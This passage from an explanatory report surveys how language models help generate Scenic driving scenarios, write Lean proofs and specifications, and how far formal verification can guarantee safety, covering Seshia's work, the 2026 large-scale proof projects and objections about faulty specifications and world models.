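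The smallest model in the expert study, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on the automatic checks. Its programs compiled 90% of the time and could produce a CARLA simulation 83% of the time, compared with 87% and 70% for GPT-4o. But its simulations often left out key elements or added unwanted ones. Whether a model's programs ran was a poor guide to their quality in this study. Across the five models, the experts' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the share of programs that produced a simulation, compared with 0.8 for textual similarity to the reference program, though five models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

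Bauerfeind and colleagues also summarise a comparison by another researcher, Xu, on 100 crashes from a different database. ScenicNL's programs compiled about 80% of the time, no more often than programs generated from a prompt with a few examples. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised the rate to 90%. Programs from a small model fine-tuned on Scenic compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% of them produced a simulation.

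*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates programs from 123 descriptions drawn from US crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a CARLA driving competition. The system writes each program one component at a time, starting with the road and the car under test, and includes the code so far in each new prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash, 76% of the programs ran in the simulator. A human evaluator rated how well those programs matched their descriptions, and the average was also 76%. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall accuracy of 58%. The match was 91% for roads but only 58% for the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, which matter most in a crash.

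Two earlier systems did much worse with the same model. ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code, and Bauerfeind and colleagues' own system both had an overall accuracy of 11%. With a plain prompt, none of Gemini 3 Flash's 123 programs ran. However, adding passages from Scenic's documentation to the best set-up cut the share of programs that ran from 76% to 57%. None of these studies include the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less help.

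Another solution is to have the model fill in a structured form, which fixed templates then turn into a Scenic program, so the model has little chance to make syntax errors. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) does this with GPT-4o mini, which fills in the form from a crash report's text and sketch. On 50 crashes, the forms agreed completely with human-written ones on the weather and the road, and 97% to 98% of the time on the vehicles and the traffic rules they broke.

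The tradeoff is that the system handles a narrower range of crashes. Its templates cover four road layouts, and the form allows only cars and trucks, so it couldn't include ScenicNL's cyclist. When a report omits a vehicle's speed, the system uses 10 metres per second. When it omits the direction, the system assumes oncoming traffic, because that is the most dangerous case. That assumption is reasonable for a stress test but poor for reconstructing what happened.

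Seshia's group now uses language models to help build test material. For *ScenicRules*, a benchmark of driving systems, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) reconstructed near-accidents from collision reports this way. The benchmark also states how the tested car should behave, which a description of traffic does not. It has 19 objectives, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance, and an order of priority among them. Breaking a rule adds 2ᵐ points to a drive's penalty score, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In their four-rule example, a collision adds 8 points and passing too close on the right adds 1, so a drive with both faults scores 9.

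### ScenicProver: from scenes to guarantees

Once a Scenic program exists, *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) can use it to calculate a lower limit on the probability that a system behaves safely in the scenes the program describes. The tool splits the system into components with contracts and combines three kinds of evidence: simulated tests, proofs checked by Lean, and stated assumptions such as a manufacturer's guarantee.

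One case study is a simplified emergency brake that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The study assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. If the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 19.5, 20.4 and 60, the median is 20.4, which is close to the true distance despite the camera's error. One can prove without simulation that the median is within a given error of the true distance whenever two of the readings are.

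Both guarantees apply in 35% of the scenes, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%. After eight hours, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a minimum of 91.55%. Both minimums are for scenes drawn from the Scenic program, so they depend on any guesses a language model made about the speeds or the weather.

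Language models can also write the proofs. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, which took a long time. For a second case study of similar complexity, a drone flying along a wall in wind, Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, so the model cannot change what it has to prove, and Lean checks the proofs it writes.

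## Seshia's view of what formal methods can check, and the objections

Seshia regards language models as a new component in a method his field already had. In the abstract of his 2025 keynote at Embedded Systems Week, he writes that he began combining machine learning with deductive tools more than 20 years ago. He names oracle-guided learning and "verification by reduction to synthesis" as principles that cover the use of language models. He also sees uses for AI at every level, from the internals of solvers to the translation of natural language into UCLID5 models.

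### Verification by reduction to synthesis

A proof about a system often needs a fact that is stated in neither the system nor the requirement. Suppose a counter x starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step, and the requirement is that x never equals 7. A step-by-step proof can't rely on the requirement alone, because if x is 5, it is not 7 now but will be after the next step. The counter never reaches 5, but the requirement doesn't rule it out.

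The missing ingredient is an invariant, like those used for loops. Here it is the statement "x is even". In general, if Init describes the starting states, Step relates each state s to the next state s′, and P is the requirement, one needs a statement Inv for which three formulas are always true:

- Init(s) ⇒ Inv(s)
- Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′)
- Inv(s) ⇒ P(s)

Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and no even number is 7. The proof task is now to find Inv. If a language model proposed "x is a multiple of 4", the second formula would fail at x = 0, since the next value is 2.

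The search can still be very hard. In *Synthesis in Uclid5* (2020), Mora, Cheang and colleagues built synthesis into the group's verification tool and used it to generate 25 test problems. All of them had simple, known solutions that the synthesis engines of the time could not find. A language model is attractive here as a better source of guesses.

An earlier joint paper, *UCLID5* (2018), applies the reduction to generating environment models and specifications as well as invariants. The check is much weaker for environment models and specifications. A wrong Inv makes at least one of the formulas fail, but if someone types 9 instead of 7 in the requirement, all three formulas are still true and the solver proves the wrong theorem.

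### Checking an output and verifying a model

Seshia's 2021 slides show a verifier with three inputs: the system, its environment and the specification. When LLMLift proves a translation correct, the "system" is the translated program and does not include the language model. The solver would accept the same program if a person had written it.

Verifying the language model itself would mean proving something about everything the neural network could output. None of the group's language-model tools does this. Their successes are evidence that people can safely use some outputs of an unreliable model, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone can prove the model reliable.

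Seshia's joint work on "verified AI" deals with that harder problem, mostly for vehicles with learned components. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) list five difficulties: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building fast enough verification tools, and designing systems to be correct from the start. They illustrate the specification problem with a module that distinguishes people from other objects around a car. A full specification would need a mathematical definition of how a person can look to a camera. They add that it may be impossible to write a specification for tasks like the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

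Seshia and his colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle rather than its learned module. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state precisely and doesn't mention the module. For the module itself, they think an approximate specification, which software could infer from examples of behaviour, may be enough. Specifying the whole system works well for cars but helps less with a chatbot, because the system's behaviour is a conversation and no single measurable quantity captures what a good answer is.

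In 2024 Seshia and other researchers defined a family of approaches that they call "guaranteed safe AI", with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

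The proof depends on the other two components, and the main objections to Seshia's programme are that either of them may be wrong.

### Errors in the specification

Martin Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development. In *Prediction*, he argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. But he expects specification to become the difficult part, since someone still has to know whether the proved properties are the ones that matter.

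Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, accept that the bugs were real. But they argue that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification, and the AI had written both. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is "very optimistic" about the technology but takes little confidence from the words "formally verified", because people use them for very different things.

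This objection is weak against LLMLift, because the source program is the specification, but much stronger against SPEAC, whose faulty traffic light passed every compiler check.

PolyVer shows that a language model can safely write specifications in some circumstances. The contracts the model writes are intermediate steps in a larger proof, so later checks catch any that are false or too weak. The model can cause serious harm only if it also writes the final requirement, because no later step depends on that requirement being right.

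### Large proofs in 2026

By far the largest test of AI-written proofs so far supports Seshia's view of the division of labour. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

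The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs "fuzz tests" on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site OpenNET, software automatically turned each existing fuzz test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

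Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. This also fits the propose-and-check method, since when a proof fails, the code often has a bug.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee is limited to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and to a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and Linux. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The guaranteed property is only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers put in the code). A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it unless an assertion checked the output.

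According to OpenNET, Claude also produced a proof that covered more than crashes, showing that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. People had already agreed in that standard what the code should do.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved stronger properties of one piece of software, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified program at the machine-code level.

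A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked autonomously. The result depends on about 26,000 lines whose accuracy Lean cannot check, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor's instructions work. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof, so anyone checking the result has far less to read, but at 50 lines to a page it is still about 520 pages. Cryptographers also had precise definitions of properties such as forward secrecy long before this project, and most software has no comparable definitions.

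### Why models are better at proofs than at specifications

In March 2026 AI4FM, a research project at Loyola University Chicago, reported much weaker results after asking 30 language models from eight families to write 205 specifications from natural-language descriptions. The specifications were in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may change from one state to the next. The best model's specifications had the right meaning only 8.6% of the time, and larger models were not reliably better.

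This is compatible with 180 million lines of correct proof. A project can succeed even if the model writes a valid proof only once in a hundred attempts, because the checker rejects the other 99. But if the model writes a faithful specification 8.6% of the time, no solver can pick out the eight or nine good ones in a hundred, because faithfulness depends on what somebody meant. TLA+ is also a low-resource language, so unfamiliarity with it may explain part of the failure. The SPEAC experiments found the same problem with UCLID5.

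*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a better idea of what a strong model can do. It contains 500 real bug reports from software projects, each with a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof. The researchers gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8, and about a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. When they supplied a correct formal specification, the share of bugs it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification and verify against that, it did no better than with no specification.

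Ma and colleagues found that 56% of the model's own specifications passed their audit. They also report that 51% of the specifications from resolved bugs and 92% of those from unresolved ones failed it. These figures can't all describe the same specifications under the same test, because a 56% pass rate implies a 44% failure rate, which is lower than either group's. It is safer to conclude that roughly half were adequate, which is far better than 8.6%, though the languages, tasks and grading differ.

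The usual fault was that a specification described only part of the required behaviour. One of the bugs made Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, cut off parts of some histograms. The correct specification requires the edges of the chart to enclose every data point, and each edge to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, edges at −100 and 100 would be acceptable for data between 0 and 3. A solver would prove such a program correct, even though the user would see a tiny histogram in the middle of an otherwise empty chart.

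Yet AI agents also wrote the 500 correct specifications in the benchmark. They had advantages that the tested model lacked, because they could see the human fix, the faulty code and the tests. They also had to pass a series of checks:

- The specification must reject the original faulty program.
- It must reject most programs made by changing a single operator in the correct one.
- Other AI agents try to write a wrong program that the specification accepts.
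- They also look for inputs on which the specification conflicts with the real, corrected code.

This suggests that a strong model can write the formal language well enough, and that the hard part is working out the intended behaviour from a vague request. Ma and colleagues state that, even with all these checks, nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an informal intention.

The distinguishing-input query from Seshia's own framework could help here. Given two candidate specifications for the histogram, a solver could find a chart that one accepts and the other rejects, and a person could say whether the chart looks right. People find that much easier than reading logical formulas. However, the query would expose only mistakes on which the candidates disagree, and several candidates from one model may share the same misunderstanding.

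*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that AI-written formal models can be correct yet very hard to prove anything about, much as working code can be hard to maintain. The person or AI writing the formal model has to anticipate what the prover can handle.

### Errors in the model of the world

Suppose designers prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second can always stop within 30 metres. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The proof assumes a dry road with μ = 0.7, which gives a distance of about 29 metres. On ice, μ may be 0.1, and the car needs about 204 metres. The guarantee then fails because the proof's model of the road is wrong, even though its reasoning contains no mistake.

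Seshia raised this objection to his own programme early on, writing with colleagues that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. Formal verification traditionally handles this by assuming the environment can do anything the designers can't rule out. In traffic, that assumption produces endless false alarms, because if other drivers can do anything, some of them can always cause a crash.

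Their main proposal is for the design tools to identify the assumptions about the environment that the proof needs, in a form the car can monitor while driving. If an assumption fails, the car can warn the driver or switch to a simpler, safer mode. By 2022 the same three researchers accepted that there will always be environments without a provable guarantee, which makes such run-time safeguards more important.

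Monitoring works well for assumptions that somebody has thought of and that a sensor can measure. In the ScenicProver brake study, the laser's guarantee holds only when there is no rain or snow, and a car can detect rain. The radar's guarantee requires the car ahead to be wide enough, which is harder to check because measuring the width depends on the sensors in question. If the designers left friction out of the model, the tools cannot list it as an assumption.

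Another answer is to restrict what people build. A reply to the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for designing systems so that their safety can be formally verified. ScenicProver's emergency brake is a small example, since it uses a median, which makes the proof easy. But simplifying a system's design doesn't simplify the environment it operates in.

The objection is much weaker for software, which helps explain why the big results of 2026 are about code. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and manufacturers work hard to make chips behave as it describes. Some gaps remain, though. If a model of the processor records only the result of each instruction, for example, a proof cannot rule out attacks that recover a secret key by measuring how long the program takes.

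Probabilities offer a partial solution for physical systems. ScenicProver, for example, calculates a minimum probability of safe behaviour. But someone still has to choose the distribution of scenes. If icy roads make up 1% of the scenes in the program but 10% of a region's winter driving, the calculated minimum may be too high for that region. Seshia still treats this as a central problem. *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, the abstract of his talk at the Netys conference in June 2026, names environment and world modelling as a particular focus.
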